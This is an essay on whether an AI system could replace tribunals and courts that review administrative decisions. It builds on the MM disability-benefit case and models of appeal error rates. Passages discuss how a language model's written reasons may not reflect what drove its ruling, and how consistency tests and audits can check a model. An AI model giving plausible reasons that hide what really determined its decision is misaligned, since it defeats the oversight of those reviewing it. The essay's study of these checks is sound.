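# Could an AI Replace the Courts That Review Administrative Decisions, and Who Would Review It?

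## What courts do when they review administrative decisions

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. Most legal systems have some form of it, and it covers everyday government decisions, such as who may enter the country and what a landowner may build. The court considers whether the authority had the power to make its decision and used that power properly, not whether a better decision was available. Other checks include reconsideration within the agency and appeals to tribunals, which are specialised bodies that settle disputes less formally than courts.

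Human judges make the final decisions in this system. Whether an AI system could take over their work depends on what that work involves. Most of it can be seen in a British dispute over a disability benefit, which took more than four years to reach the country's highest court.

### One refused benefit

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs personal independence payment (PIP), a benefit for people with a long-term illness or disability, whatever their income. In February 2015 a man in his forties, whom the courts call MM to protect his identity, claimed PIP, partly because his mental health made it hard for him to deal with other people. Lady Black, one of the five Supreme Court justices who eventually heard the case, recounts what followed in the judgment she wrote, *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v MM* (Black, 2019).

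Officials score each claimant on ten daily activities, such as preparing food, and eight points qualify a claimant for the standard rate. One activity is "engaging with other people face to face". A claimant who needs "prompting", meaning encouragement or explanation from another person, scores two points. A claimant who needs "social support", which must come from someone trained or experienced in giving it, scores four. DWP gave MM two points for this activity and refused his claim, which would have succeeded if he had scored four.

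A claimant who disagrees with DWP's decision must ask it to reconsider, and can appeal only once it has done so. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a statistical release for England and Wales, calls this step mandatory reconsideration. Black does not describe it in MM's case. DWP reviews the original decision and the claimant's grounds, then changes the award or leaves it as it is. Between January 2021 and December 2025, DWP made 3.6 million initial decisions after an assessment. Claimants asked for reconsideration of 20% of them, and DWP changed the award in 16% of the reconsiderations it completed.

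MM then appealed to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP. It hears the whole claim afresh and can replace DWP's decision with its own. Under the Social Security Act 1998, the tribunal need not consider issues that the appeal does not raise, and it must ignore circumstances that arose after DWP's decision. MM could therefore bring new evidence about his condition at the time of the decision, but not about any later decline. He and his partner both gave evidence, and his partner also represented him. The tribunal sided with DWP. Its judge explained in a few sentences that two points was the right score and that MM did not need social support "as defined".

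MM's case then went to the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law. A claimant needs permission to bring one. In *GAH v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, a recent PIP case published by The National Archives, the judge gave permission in November 2025 because the claimant had an arguable case, and six weeks later the government supported her appeal. When the Upper Tribunal finds a legal error, the statutory section on *Proceedings on appeal to Upper Tribunal* allows it to set the first decision aside. If it does, it must either send the case back or remake the decision. According to the official notes to the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007* (2007), it can find facts if it remakes the decision, and can ask for a different panel if it sends the case back. In MM's case, the Upper Tribunal found that the First-tier Tribunal had not adequately explained its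 choice of two points or established enough facts to support it. It ordered a rehearing and gave directions on what "social support" meant.

The government accepted the rehearing but objected to the directions, and appealed on that point to the Inner House of the Court of Session, Scotland's civil appeal court. An appeal court at that level has much the same choices as the Upper Tribunal. It can set the decision aside and then either return the case or remake the decision, under a provision quoted in a judgment on The National Archives' website about a claimant who walked with crutches. The Inner House refused the appeal, with a small change to the directions, and the government then appealed to the Supreme Court.

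In July 2019 the Supreme Court interpreted the words to mean that prompting can count as social support if the claimant needs it from someone trained or experienced in helping people through social situations. The helper need not be in the room at the time. The court also narrowed the Inner House's wording, which would have counted expert help that was merely more effective than a friend's. It did not decide whether MM should receive the money. Black noted that he was still waiting for a tribunal to find the facts.

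### Appeal and judicial review

MM's first hearing was a merits appeal, in which the reviewing body may replace the decision with the one it thinks right. Even if sensible people could disagree about whether he needed trained help, the First-tier Tribunal was free to prefer its own answer. A court conducting judicial review would have to let the official's answer stand in that case, provided that the official had understood the law and reached the answer fairly.

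None of the later stages was judicial review in the strict sense. Parliament had given MM an appeal on points of law, and courts generally expect people to use an appeal where they have one. Judicial review is for complaints that an appeal doesn't cover. For example, *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025) reports that DWP has used an opaque algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, another benefit, to investigate. A benefit appeal seldom covers that kind of choice, so a person with a complaint about it would probably have to seek judicial review, which in England and Wales is heard by the Administrative Court.

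Lord Sales, who also sat on MM's case, describes the grounds on which that court can intervene. The plainest is legal error. An authority has only the powers that the law gives it, and an official who misreads the statute may exceed them, for instance by insisting that prompting can never be social support. A decision is procedurally unfair if the decision-maker has a stake in the outcome or fails to hear from the people affected. Officials must also weigh every consideration that the statute makes relevant and disregard those it rules out. Since PIP is not means-tested, an official who refused a claim because the claimant had savings would break that rule. Unreasonableness is the hardest ground to prove, because the decision must fall outside the range of reasonable responses open to the official. In some cases the court also asks whether the decision was proportionate.

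Another rule forbids officials to restrict their own discretion. They must be willing to consider the individual case, so an official who adopts an algorithm's result without thinking may act unlawfully even if the result is sensible.

The court decides a narrow question through a simple procedure. Sales explains that it works mostly from documents, ordinarily hears no witnesses and usually needs no experts, because the parties seldom dispute the facts. In return, the authority owes a duty of candour, which requires it to explain fully the facts that bear on the case. If the claimant wins, the court usually cancels the decision and the authority decides again, sometimes reaching the same result for better reasons.

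Few judicial review claims reach a full hearing. The Upper Tribunal handles judicial review in immigration matters, and *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports that from April to June 2026 its judges ruled on about 1,200 applications and let 14% proceed to a full hearing. They decided 34 full hearings in the same quarter, and claimants won 47% of them.

### What review provides besides correcting errors

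Reconsideration and appeal can both correct a mistake, but in reconsideration the department judges its own decision. DWP changed the award in 16% of reconsiderations, while the tribunal overturned 65% of the decisions that reached a hearing. These rates cover different cases, since only about a third of completed reconsiderations led to an appeal, presumably those with stronger claims or more stubborn claimants. A tribunal that meets people can also learn things that the official never knew. Nor does the 65% rate mean that most refusals are wrong, since tribunal hearings overturned only 3% of all the initial decisions in the period. Perhaps more telling, the DWP release shows that the department conceded 19% of appeals before the hearing, having already had one chance to reconsider. New evidence may explain some of those concessions, but the prospect of an independent hearing probably explains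 others. An AI reviewer (an AI system that would check administrative decisions in place of a court or tribunal) would not provide that independence, however accurate it was, if the executive bought it, configured it and could switch it off.

Courts must also give the public reasons for their decisions. British law places no general duty on public bodies to explain themselves, as Sales points out, though it usually implies one where a decision is judicial in nature. MM won his rehearing largely because of this duty, since the First-tier Tribunal had explained too little for anyone to tell whether its decision was right.

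Under the doctrine of precedent, published reasons then bind later cases. The Supreme Court's ruling in MM's case concerned the meaning of two words, so it applied to everyone whom DWP had scored on the same activity. DWP's *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026) reports that the department identified around 326,000 people who had received two points for prompting and might deserve more. The department also invited about 275,000 people who had scored nothing on the activity to ask for a review if they thought the ruling on timing affected them, and about 4,800 did. The checks ran from 2021 to 2025. An error by a final court would affect other cases in the same way.

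Finally, a court gives an individual a remedy against the state. A minister who loses has to comply, and can't overrule the tribunal as a superior might overrule a junior official. People who disagreed with the outcome of the MM checks could seek reconsideration and then appeal. DWP changed around 390 of those outcomes on reconsideration and paid out about £2.8 million more as a result.

At the end of June 2026, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had 129,000 open cases, 63% more than a year earlier, and the cases it closed that quarter had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*. Such delays are a good part of the appeal of using machines. Sales gives consistency as another reason, since software might be able to compare a new decision with every past one, which no official or judge can do.

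### How a language model would decide the claim

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would decide MM's claim by generating text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which word or piece of a word comes next. They then train it further to give the kinds of answer they want. An operator would give the model the regulations, the medical report and MM's own account, and instruct it to decide. The model would calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, select one, add it and repeat until it had produced a ruling with reasons.

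The model generates its reasons by the same process as its result, and nothing guarantees that those reasons describe what determined the result. The phrasing of MM's statement or the order of the documents might make refusal more likely, while the written reasons discuss only the definition of social support. Having the model reason before it concludes helps somewhat, because the text it has already written affects what it writes next. But everything else in the file still influences the conclusion, and the reasoning may leave some of that out.

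Judges, too, can be wrong about their own motives. Appeal courts therefore test the reasons judges give against the evidence and the statute, and they could test a model's reasons in the same way. This would catch bad arguments, but it could easily miss cases where the argument was good and something else had caused the result. Courts already have a related worry about officials. Sales notes that courts resist new reasons an authority offers after a challenge, since even an honest official may shape the explanation to fit the complaint.

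### Four places for an AI system

Suppose that DWP's software had refused MM's claim with no official deciding it. Human judges could review that automated decision much as they reviewed the real one, but evidence would be the difficulty. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, suggests that where an authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and require a human official to make it again. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that explaining the model would not be enough. Judicial review covers the whole process behind a decision, including why the authority commissioned the system, what data went into it and what staff did with its output. They observe that often nobody thinks to keep records of those things.

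If MM's tribunal had only used AI to summarise the medical reports or draft its reasons, the judge would still have made the decision and answered for it. How much that means in practice depends on the judge. Sales suggests that officials who rely on software must exercise real oversight, be able to change the outcome and have considered all the relevant data. The same conditions seem fair for a tribunal.

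Other proposals would have an AI system do the reviewing. It might replace the First-tier Tribunal and decide MM's appeal. If he lost, he could take the case to a human judge. A full rehearing would make the AI system's ruling provisional, whereas an appeal on points of law would leave most of its findings of fact in place. An AI system might instead replace the Supreme Court, and then nobody would have the authority to reverse its decisions.

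A judge who reviews DWP's software or reads a machine's summary remains the reviewer, whatever current statutes allow. Critics argue that an AI reviewer is subordinate if humans may overturn it and uncheckable if they may not. This dilemma applies only to an AI that decides first, subject to a human appeal, or one that has the last word.

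## The argument that an AI court is either inferior or uncheckable

The dilemma seems to have no standard published statement. One way to set it out is as six premises:

1. Humans either may overturn an AI reviewer's decisions or may not.
2. If they may, humans must be better than the AI at deciding these cases.
3. If humans are better at it, the AI should not replace them.
4. If humans may not overturn the AI, only a better algorithm could check it.
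5. No better algorithm exists, since the government would otherwise be using it.
6. Nobody should give the last word on the state's decisions to a system that nobody can check.

Anyone who accepts all six premises must conclude that an AI should not replace the courts. The argument also applies to mixed arrangements. If humans could overturn an AI reviewer's rulings on law but not its findings of fact, the rulings would count as inferior and the findings as uncheckable. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore reject a premise, and the most doubtful are the claim that a power to overturn the AI implies superiority over it and the claim that only a better algorithm could check it.

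Pomahač (2026), in *Umělá inteligence a soudní přezkum* ("Artificial intelligence and judicial review"), comes close to parts of the argument. He notes that officials' decisions already go through administrative review, then judicial review and often a review of that review, and he doubts that AI can make such a system as efficient as people expect. He also reports that two American researchers, Posner and Saran, think society wants human judges to keep final control, even where a machine could first work out a formal answer to a judicial review claim. But he doesn't argue that this control would show that the machine is inferior.

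### What a power to overturn implies

The law decides which body may overturn another's decisions, and it need not choose the one that decides best. In MM's case, the Upper Tribunal overturned the First-tier Tribunal's decision and then left a tribunal below to find the facts, which would have been strange if the power to overturn belonged to the body that was better at the whole job. The Upper Tribunal's strength was in law. Independence can also justify the power, as it does when a tribunal overturns a DWP decision.

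A court can also be open to reversal without ever being reversed. Shavell (2006) argues in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* that the threat of an appeal improves decisions even when nobody appeals. Adjudicators who can foresee which decisions would provoke an appeal have a reason to avoid them, so the public gets better decisions without paying for more hearings. A judge who is never reversed may owe that record partly to the court above her, but that court's existence is no reason to call her inferior.

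A language model has no salary or reputation to protect, so the threat of reversal would have to work through people. The company that supplied the model might lose its contract if appeal judges kept overturning the model's decisions. Its developers could also use the reversals as training examples, though this would help only if the reversals were mostly right.

The dilemma depends on ranking humans and the AI against each other, which assumes that people know which decisions are better. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, criticises defenders of automated decisions for the same assumption. Someone can know all the facts and still be unsure what ought to happen, which philosophers call normative uncertainty. For example, the courts that heard MM's case gave different accounts of "social support", and nobody could have marked an AI's answer right or wrong without first choosing one of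 those accounts.

To set this problem aside, the arithmetic below is based on the assumption that every case has a right answer. This assumption is easier to accept in a dispute about whether a claimant can cook a meal than in one about what a statute means.

### A thousand cases and a hundred appeals

Suppose an AI reviewer decides 1,000 benefit disputes and gets 50 wrong, an accuracy of 95%. The losing parties appeal 100 of these decisions to a human judge, and 40 of the 100 are wrong. The judge is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI was.

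She corrects 32 of the 40 wrong decisions and misses eight. She also overturns 12 of the 60 decisions that the AI got right. Another ten wrong decisions never reach her, because nobody appealed them. The 30 errors that remain are those ten, the eight she missed and the 12 she introduced.

If the same judge reheard all 1,000 cases, she would correct 40 of the 50 errors but spoil 190 of the 950 right decisions.

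| Arrangement | Errors corrected | Right decisions spoiled | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Judge hears the 100 appeals | 32 | 12 | 30 |
| Judge rehears all 1,000 cases | 40 | 190 | 200 |

The judge is much less accurate than the AI overall, yet her power to overturn its decisions removes two fifths of the errors. The usefulness of her power therefore does not show that she is the better decision-maker.

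The human reviewer is right in 80 of the 100 appealed cases, and the AI was right in only 60, so a defender of the dilemma could reply that she is better in the cases that matter. But this does not show that the AI should not replace her in the other 900. If she decided those too, there would be 200 errors in total instead of 30.

The example follows a general rule. Let *w* be the share of wrong decisions among those that the judge reviews, and let *a* be her accuracy, which is the same for right and wrong decisions. For each decision she reviews, she corrects an error with probability *aw* and spoils a right decision with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*). The net gain is the difference between them:

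*aw* − (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) = *w* + *a* − 1

Review therefore reduces errors when *w* is greater than 1 − *a*. If a judge is right 80% of the time, her review reduces errors only when more than 20% of the decisions she reviews are wrong. Among the 100 appeals, 40% of the decisions were wrong, so each appeal removed 0.2 errors on average. Among all 1,000 cases, only 5% were wrong, so each rehearing added 0.15 errors on average.

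The AI's overall accuracy matters to the rule only through its effect on *w*, which also depends on who appeals.

Real judges are seldom equally accurate on right and wrong decisions, because many of them defer to the first decision unless they find a clear mistake. Suppose a deferential judge corrects only half of the wrong decisions she sees but overturns just 5% of the right ones. In the same 100 appeals she would correct 20 errors and introduce three, leaving 33 errors overall, only three more than the bolder judge. More generally, if a judge corrects a share *c* of the wrong decisions and overturns a share *s* of the right ones, review reduces errors when *w* is greater than *s* / (*s* + *c*). For the deferential judge that threshold is about 9%, so her review can reduce errors even when most of the decisions appealed were right. Statutes that limit appeals to points of law push judges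 towards this kind of deference.

Judges can defer too much to the AI. A judge who approved all of its decisions would avoid overturning correct ones but would never fix its mistakes, so claimants would wait for a hearing that could not help them.

### Why losing parties improve the odds

The example depends on an uneven pattern of appeals, in which 80% of the people whom the AI treated wrongly appealed but only about 6% of the others did. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) gives an economic explanation of how this could happen. Litigants have information about mistakes, and an appeals process lets society use it. The process is also inexpensive because the higher tribunal hears only the cases that someone brings to it, so it may be a better use of money than making every first hearing more thorough.

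MM, for instance, knew how he coped with strangers and could see whether the medical report had left that out. An AI reviewer working from the report would not detect the omission. An appeal could then give the judge the missing evidence, raising both her accuracy and the share of wrong decisions she sees.

Besides knowledge of the error, the explanation depends on the cost of appealing, at least in time and worry, which people are more willing to bear when they expect to win. Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1996) gives the condition for a perfect separation, in which everyone who suffered an error appeals and nobody else does. The cost of an appeal must be less than its expected value to someone who suffered an error and more than its expected value to someone who did not.

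With the judge from the example, suppose winning is worth £5,000 to a claimant. An appeal against a wrong decision succeeds 80% of the time, so it is worth £4,000. An appeal against a right decision succeeds 20% of the time, so it is worth £1,000. If appealing costs the claimant the equivalent of £2,000, only those with good cases will appeal. If it costs £500, everyone who lost will appeal, but adding a £1,000 fee would put off those with bad cases. If it costs £4,500, nobody will appeal, but help worth £2,000, such as free representation, would bring back those with good cases.

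This works only if the judge is more likely to overturn a wrong decision than a right one. If she is equally accurate on both, she needs to be right more than half the time. With a judge who was right 60% of the time, an appeal would be worth £3,000 to a wronged claimant and £2,000 to anyone else, so a cost of £2,500 would still separate them. All 50 wronged claimants would appeal and nobody else would, so she would correct 30 errors without overturning any right decisions, improving on the AI's 95% accuracy despite being less accurate herself.

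Shavell replied to Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"*. They disagreed mainly about Shavell's assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened in the court below. If only wronged parties appealed, a judge could infer that every appellant deserved to win. But once judges acted on that inference, people with bad cases would appeal too, and the inference would no longer be valid. Shavell answered that judges do not reason this way. The civil procedure teachers he asked agreed that it would be unseemly, and perhaps an error in itself, for a judge to give the fact of an appeal as a reason for her ruling.

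In the example, the AI's record is 95% overall but 60% in the appealed cases. A judge hearing appeals from the AI would be badly misled if she used the overall record to estimate how likely it was to be right in the case before her.

Actual appeals fall between perfect separation and a random sample. The PIP figures suggest considerable separation, since tribunals overturned 65% of the decisions they heard, but the overturned decisions were a very small share of all those DWP made. If, for illustration, the tribunals correctly judged 80% of both the right and the wrong decisions, about three quarters of the decisions they heard were wrong. "Wrong" here means mistaken about the claimant's entitlement, not careless, since some of those decisions may have been reasonable on the evidence the official had.

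A court can also select cases itself. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, concludes from a simplified model that society should not use appeals when the chance of success is below a threshold, and that when the chance is in a middle range, the appeal court should first decide whether to hear the case. The 1 − *a* rule counts only errors, so including the cost of hearings would raise the threshold. In the example, 100 appeals removed 20 errors, or one for every five hearings.

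The selection fails if the people whom the AI treats wrongly are those who find it hardest to appeal. A claimant who is poor, ill or without an adviser may give up on a strong case, while someone with a weaker case and a lawyer carries on. Suppose that only ten of the 50 wronged claimants appeal, along with the same 60 whom the AI treated correctly. Wrong decisions now make up 14% of the appeals, which is below the judge's threshold of 20%. With the same accuracy as before, she corrects eight errors and introduces 12, so the total number of errors rises from 50 to 54.

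Unequal resources can affect the first decision too. Hübert (2019), in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges*, uses a formal model to show that an unbiased trial judge may systematically favour the party with more resources if she dislikes reversal enough. He also finds that letting litigants decide whether to appeal can allow judges to put less effort into getting cases right. This complicates Shavell's claim that the threat of appeal improves decisions. An AI reviewer trained on reversals could also come to favour parties with more resources, because its training examples would come mostly from people who had managed to appeal.

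Appeals would not catch every error. A claimant who wins when she should have lost has no reason to complain, and the authority may never notice. Someone would also have to check a random sample of decisions to find such errors.

### Checks that need no better judge

The other half of the dilemma concerns an AI whose decisions humans may not overturn. It combines two claims, that no better algorithm exists and that nothing else could check the AI. These claims are hard to reconcile, because to know that no algorithm is better, somebody must be able to compare algorithms, and a method of comparison is itself a check.

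*Golem AI*, an essay on a personal blog, describes a circularity that makes this comparison hard. Developers train a system on past human decisions and then declare it correct when it reproduces them. This test cannot show that a system is better than the people it copied. A government that claimed to have the best possible reviewer would need another standard, which outsiders could then use to check the system.

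Logical consistency is one such standard. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) deals with tasks in which nobody knows the right answers. Bail decisions are one example, because nobody can find out whether a suspect kept in jail would have reoffended. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of answers that could not both be right. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to make bail decisions, it was sometimes more likely to grant a suspect bail if he had committed more crimes. People can recognize this error without being better judges than the model.

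The same method would suit benefit cases. A tester could edit a claimant's file to make their condition worse and see whether the score fell, or reorder the documents and see whether the score changed. These tests would expose some faults but not all, since a system that refused every claim would pass both.

An article in ACM Queue, a magazine for software developers, suggests evaluating models that outperform their evaluators by checking whether they accomplish their task, asking another AI to judge them, or comparing them with each other. Checking results works poorly in most benefit cases, because nothing happens later to reveal the right score. Comparing models is more useful, because if two systems disagree about whether MM should get two points or four, at least one is wrong, and a human then knows which score to check.

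Checking an answer is also often easier than producing it. A clerk who could never write a judgment can check whether the cases it cites exist, and a claimant can point to the page of a medical report that contradicts a finding. Neither needs to make better decisions than the AI. But checking a choice between two plausible readings of a statute requires redoing most of the work.

Institutions can check a system without checking each decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) considers how courts should review government agencies that use AI. One option is to make agencies explain each decision, but the explanation may be a rationalisation that shows only that the agency can produce a plausible one. The paper prefers that courts defer to a proper audit of the system. Courts and legislatures would decide what the audit had to cover, and would leave to others only the technical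 evaluation they could not do themselves. A challenger could point out gaps in the audit but could not simply assert that AI is untrustworthy.

A human body could audit an AI reviewer in much the same way, and could suspend or replace the system even if it could not improve on any single ruling. This would be a check on the system, but it would offer little to an individual claimant, because an auditor could find that the system is wrong 5% of the time without learning which claimants it wronged.

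Another problem with the claim that only a better decision-maker can check the AI is that it also applies to the highest human courts. No better court sits above the UK Supreme Court, so by the dilemma's reasoning the justices are uncheckable too, and nobody should give them the last word. Few people would accept that. A final decision can be wrong, and legal systems accept final courts partly because they have other ways to restrain them. Anyone who thinks human courts are different must rely on those other restraints, and whether they would also work for an AI is an open question.

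Checks on error might well work less effectively in an AI court. Five justices heard MM's case, and any of them could have dissented, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes. Pomahač thinks it highly imprudent to make administrative judges dependent on AI, particularly if agencies automate as well. If the Department for Work and Pensions and the court used the same model, the court might repeat the department's mistake instead of catching it. This objection seems stronger than the dilemma that an AI court is either inferior or uncheckable, and it depends on how the court and the department buy their systems, not on whether a better algorithm exists.

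### When the AI improves

A defender of the dilemma can give up both disputed claims and still raise a serious problem. As an AI reviewer gets better, a human who overturns it is more likely to be wrong. Eventually human reversals do more harm than good, and anyone who wants to keep allowing them has to give a reason other than accuracy.

The original example shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose the AI improves until it gets only ten of the 1,000 cases wrong. As before, 80% of the wronged claimants appeal, or eight people, along with 60 people whose cases the AI decided correctly. The judge is still right 80% of the time, so she corrects about six errors and introduces 12, raising the total from ten to about 16. About 65% of her reversals are now mistakes, up from 27% when the AI made 50 errors.

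Once the AI makes only about 19 errors in 1,000 cases, an accuracy of roughly 98%, the judge's review no longer reduces the number of errors, because she corrects 12 and introduces 12. The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but there will be such a point as long as people keep appealing correct decisions and the judge sometimes sides with them.

A permission stage would postpone the point at which appeals add more errors than they correct. Suppose that a second judge, also right 80% of the time, first decides which of those 68 appeals should go ahead. She would let through about six of the eight good appeals and 12 of the 60 bad ones. The first judge would then correct about five errors and introduce two or three, leaving around seven instead of ten. Two humans must now disagree with the AI before its decision is overturned. But the calculation depends on the judges' mistakes being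 independent, and two judges with similar training will probably find the same cases difficult. Even if their mistakes were independent, appeals would still add more errors than they corrected once the AI made fewer than about five errors in 1,000 decisions.

The judges might improve too, perhaps with help from AI. The 80% figure is an assumption, and experiments are needed to measure how well people actually do when they override machines.

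Another response is that some errors are worse than others. If only claimants whom the AI refused can appeal, the judge's corrections give money to people entitled to it, while her mistakes give it to people who are not. In the example with ten errors, she prevents about six wrongful refusals and makes 12 unjustified awards. A society that thought a wrongful refusal twice as bad as an unjustified award would still want her to hear the appeals, but only just.

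That reason might not last either, because developers could instruct the AI to apply the same preference for the claimant in doubtful cases, and it might do so more evenly than human judges do. Huergo Lora (2024), however, in *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas*, would accept a 10% margin of error in a tool that chose whom to inspect, since the worst result is a pointless inspection, but not in a decision with legal effects on somebody if the outcome could depend on that margin. This is a sensible limit for an unreliable tool, but a judge who is wrong 20% of the time has a larger margin of error.

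*Tale of Two Automated States* raises a similar problem in policy. It imagines a system that can show one policy to be better than another on at least one measure and worse on none, which economists call Pareto superior. Would it still be legitimate, or even legal, for a government to choose the other policy? Court cases rarely allow such a clear comparison, because one party's gain is usually the other's loss. An AI reviewer's advantage would be that it decides better on average, so the person who lost could always say that her case was one of the exceptions.

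There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep human judges. In Axios' *Can judging be automated?*, the law professor Eugene Volokh expects people to keep a role even if computers come to write better opinions, because human judges may need to step in when a case calls for developing the law. Ryan Calo, another law professor, worries about losing the human touch. He also observes that an algorithm could have produced *Dred Scott* or *Korematsu* and would not have recognized decades later that it had misjudged. Those US Supreme Court rulings, against Black Americans and Japanese Americans respectively, are now regarded as morally wrong.

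Calo's example is somewhat dated, because current language models train on a great deal of writing that condemns both rulings and can readily explain what was wrong with them. But people had to write those condemnations first, often while the rulings were still law. An accuracy test at the time that used settled law as its answer key would have marked a judge's refusal to follow *Dred Scott* as an error.

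## How legal systems end the chain of review

In chapter 29 of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes raised the problem of who can check the final authority. He was attacking the opinion that a sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power in a state, must obey the state's own laws. Hobbes argued that this would require a judge above the sovereign with the power to punish him. That judge would then be the new sovereign and would need a third to punish him in turn, "continually without end". Hobbes concluded that the sovereign is subject to the laws of nature, which he considered divine, but not to the civil law.

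The dilemma's claim that only a better algorithm could check an AI has the same structure, since that algorithm would need a better one to check it. Both arguments depend on the assumption that a check must come from something higher up. Hobbes knew of another arrangement, in which one man commands, an assembly controls taxation, and laws need the consent of both and of a third body. He thought such a state was really three factions. Britain and the United States have nevertheless governed themselves in roughly this way for centuries. Legislatures change the laws that courts apply, courts cancel ministers' decisions, and politicians have some part in choosing judges. Each can restrain the others without ranking above them, although someone must still make the final decision in any single case.

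### Final decisions can be wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argues in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, the seventh chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), that the highest court's decision can be final and still be wrong about the law, so the law is not simply whatever that court decides. He compares the court to the scorer in a game. The players at first keep score themselves, using a rule they all accept, and then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even if the players disagree. But the scorer has a duty to apply the same rule the players used, so they can still correctly say he is wrong.

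Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses. That scorer could not be wrong, because no other rule would determine the correct score. A supreme court resembles the ordinary scorer. Its decisions are final, in that no other body may overturn them, but they are not infallible. Another layer of appeal would not remove the risk of error, because appeals have to end somewhere, and whoever decided the last one could also be mistaken, drunk or dishonest.

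Anyone who read the benefit regulations could see that a final court would be wrong to refuse the standard rate to a claimant with eight points. The meaning of "social support" in MM's case was less settled. Hart accepts that courts have a choice in such cases and make law when they choose. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* observes that he denies only that this discretion turns all adjudication into "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is whatever the scorer decides. People could therefore recognise many of a final AI reviewer's errors but could not reverse them. They would find it much harder to show that the AI was wrong where the law is unsettled.

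Hart also thinks that if a scorer often makes errors and the players keep accepting them, they are now playing a different game, "scorer's discretion." Similarly, the rule that judges must apply statutes exists only while most judges follow it and treat departures as wrong. If an AI replaced the judges, other people would have to criticize its departures from the rule, and they would need to know the law well enough to do so. A country that stopped training people to decide cases might eventually lose the ability to tell a bad ruling from a good one.

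Hart's account allows for a machine that follows rules. He compares an adult chess player with a baby who happens to push a piece to the right square. The adult need not think about the rule before moving, but she will cite it if someone challenges her move, and she will criticise other players who break it. A language model can do both on request, but it can usually defend the opposite answer just as fluently. A barrister can do the same, but people don't treat her argument as evidence of how she would decide the case.

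### Why reversal proves little

Justice Robert Jackson made a related point about the U.S. Supreme Court in *Brown v. Allen* (1953), a case about whether federal courts should re-examine the convictions of state prisoners. He wrote of the justices, "we are infallible only because we are final". A court that reviews another will always reverse some decisions, he argued, because judges have different outlooks, and this does not prove that the higher court does better justice. He wrote that a "super-Supreme Court" would reverse a substantial proportion of the Supreme Court's own reversals of state courts.

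Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose a lower court and a higher court decide the same 1,000 cases, each case has two possible answers, and each court gets 900 right. If their mistakes are independent, the higher court will reverse the lower court in 180 cases, and 90 of those reversals will be mistakes. A third court of the same quality, hearing only those 180 cases, would overturn 90 of the reversals.

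But the third court would also decide 162 of the 180 cases correctly, reducing the total number of errors from 100 to 28. This assumes that the courts err independently, though. Good courts tend to disagree about hard cases, and if the third court did no better than guess in those, 100 errors would remain. No one can know in advance how much another layer of review would help, but it would certainly add expense and delay.

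Jackson's modesty about higher courts led him to want less review. The official report shows that he would have stopped federal courts from hearing most of these petitions, and that he agreed with the majority in refusing relief to four Black men whom North Carolina had sentenced to death. Justice Hugo Black dissented, pointing out that in the case of two of the men, the county's list of 10,000 potential jurors included at most 185 Black people, although Black people made up about 47% of the county's population. The state's highest court had declined to consider this because the two men's lawyers had served their appeal papers one day late. No appeal court had ever ruled on the evidence of discrimination, and the Supreme Court did not change that.

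Who makes the final decision can matter, as well as how often they get it wrong. *A Sporting Dilemma and Its Jurisprudence* (Lenta and Beck, 2006), which compares judges with cricket umpires, borrows an example from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in which the Queen loses patience with a long dispute over the electoral system and settles it herself, correctly. Citizens could still object that the decision was theirs to make. When the proper institution gets something wrong, they can at least take comfort that it had the right to decide. On this view, accuracy alone would not entitle an AI to make the final decision. But the objection would be much weaker if an elected parliament had openly voted to give the AI that authority.

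### Clauses that try to exclude the courts

Governments sometimes try to end the chain of review early with an ouster clause (called a privative clause in Canada and Australia), a statutory provision meant to exclude judicial review. The best-known British case, *Anisminic* (1969), concerned a commission that shared out compensation for British property seized in Egypt after the Suez crisis. The commission rejected a mining company's claim because the Egyptian organisation that had taken over the property was not British. The statute barred courts from questioning the commission's "determination" of a claim.

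The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that the commission had misread its instructions and considered a matter outside its powers. It reasoned that such a decision was not a real determination, so the clause did not protect it. The argument behind this reasoning is that Parliament had given the commission limited powers, and those limits would have no practical effect if the commission alone decided where they were.

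Parliament chose stronger words for the clause protecting the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies, and expressly covered the tribunal's decisions about its own jurisdiction. In *Privacy International* (2019), the Supreme Court held by four to three that the High Court could still review the tribunal's errors of law. Three Court of Appeal judges had unanimously held the opposite, so six of the ten judges across the two courts thought the clause prevented this review, but the other four prevailed. Lord Sales, who wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment, had become a Supreme Court justice by the time that court overturned it, which suggests that being reversed does not show a judge to be inferior.

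In *Crevier* (1981), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a province could not give its own tribunal the final say on the limits of that tribunal's powers. Quebec had set up a tribunal to hear appeals in professional disciplinary cases and had tried to protect its decisions from review. The court reasoned that this would effectively make the tribunal a superior court, and the constitution allows only the federal government to appoint superior court judges. Quebec therefore could not have prevented review by drafting its law more clearly, although clearer drafting might be enough in Britain.

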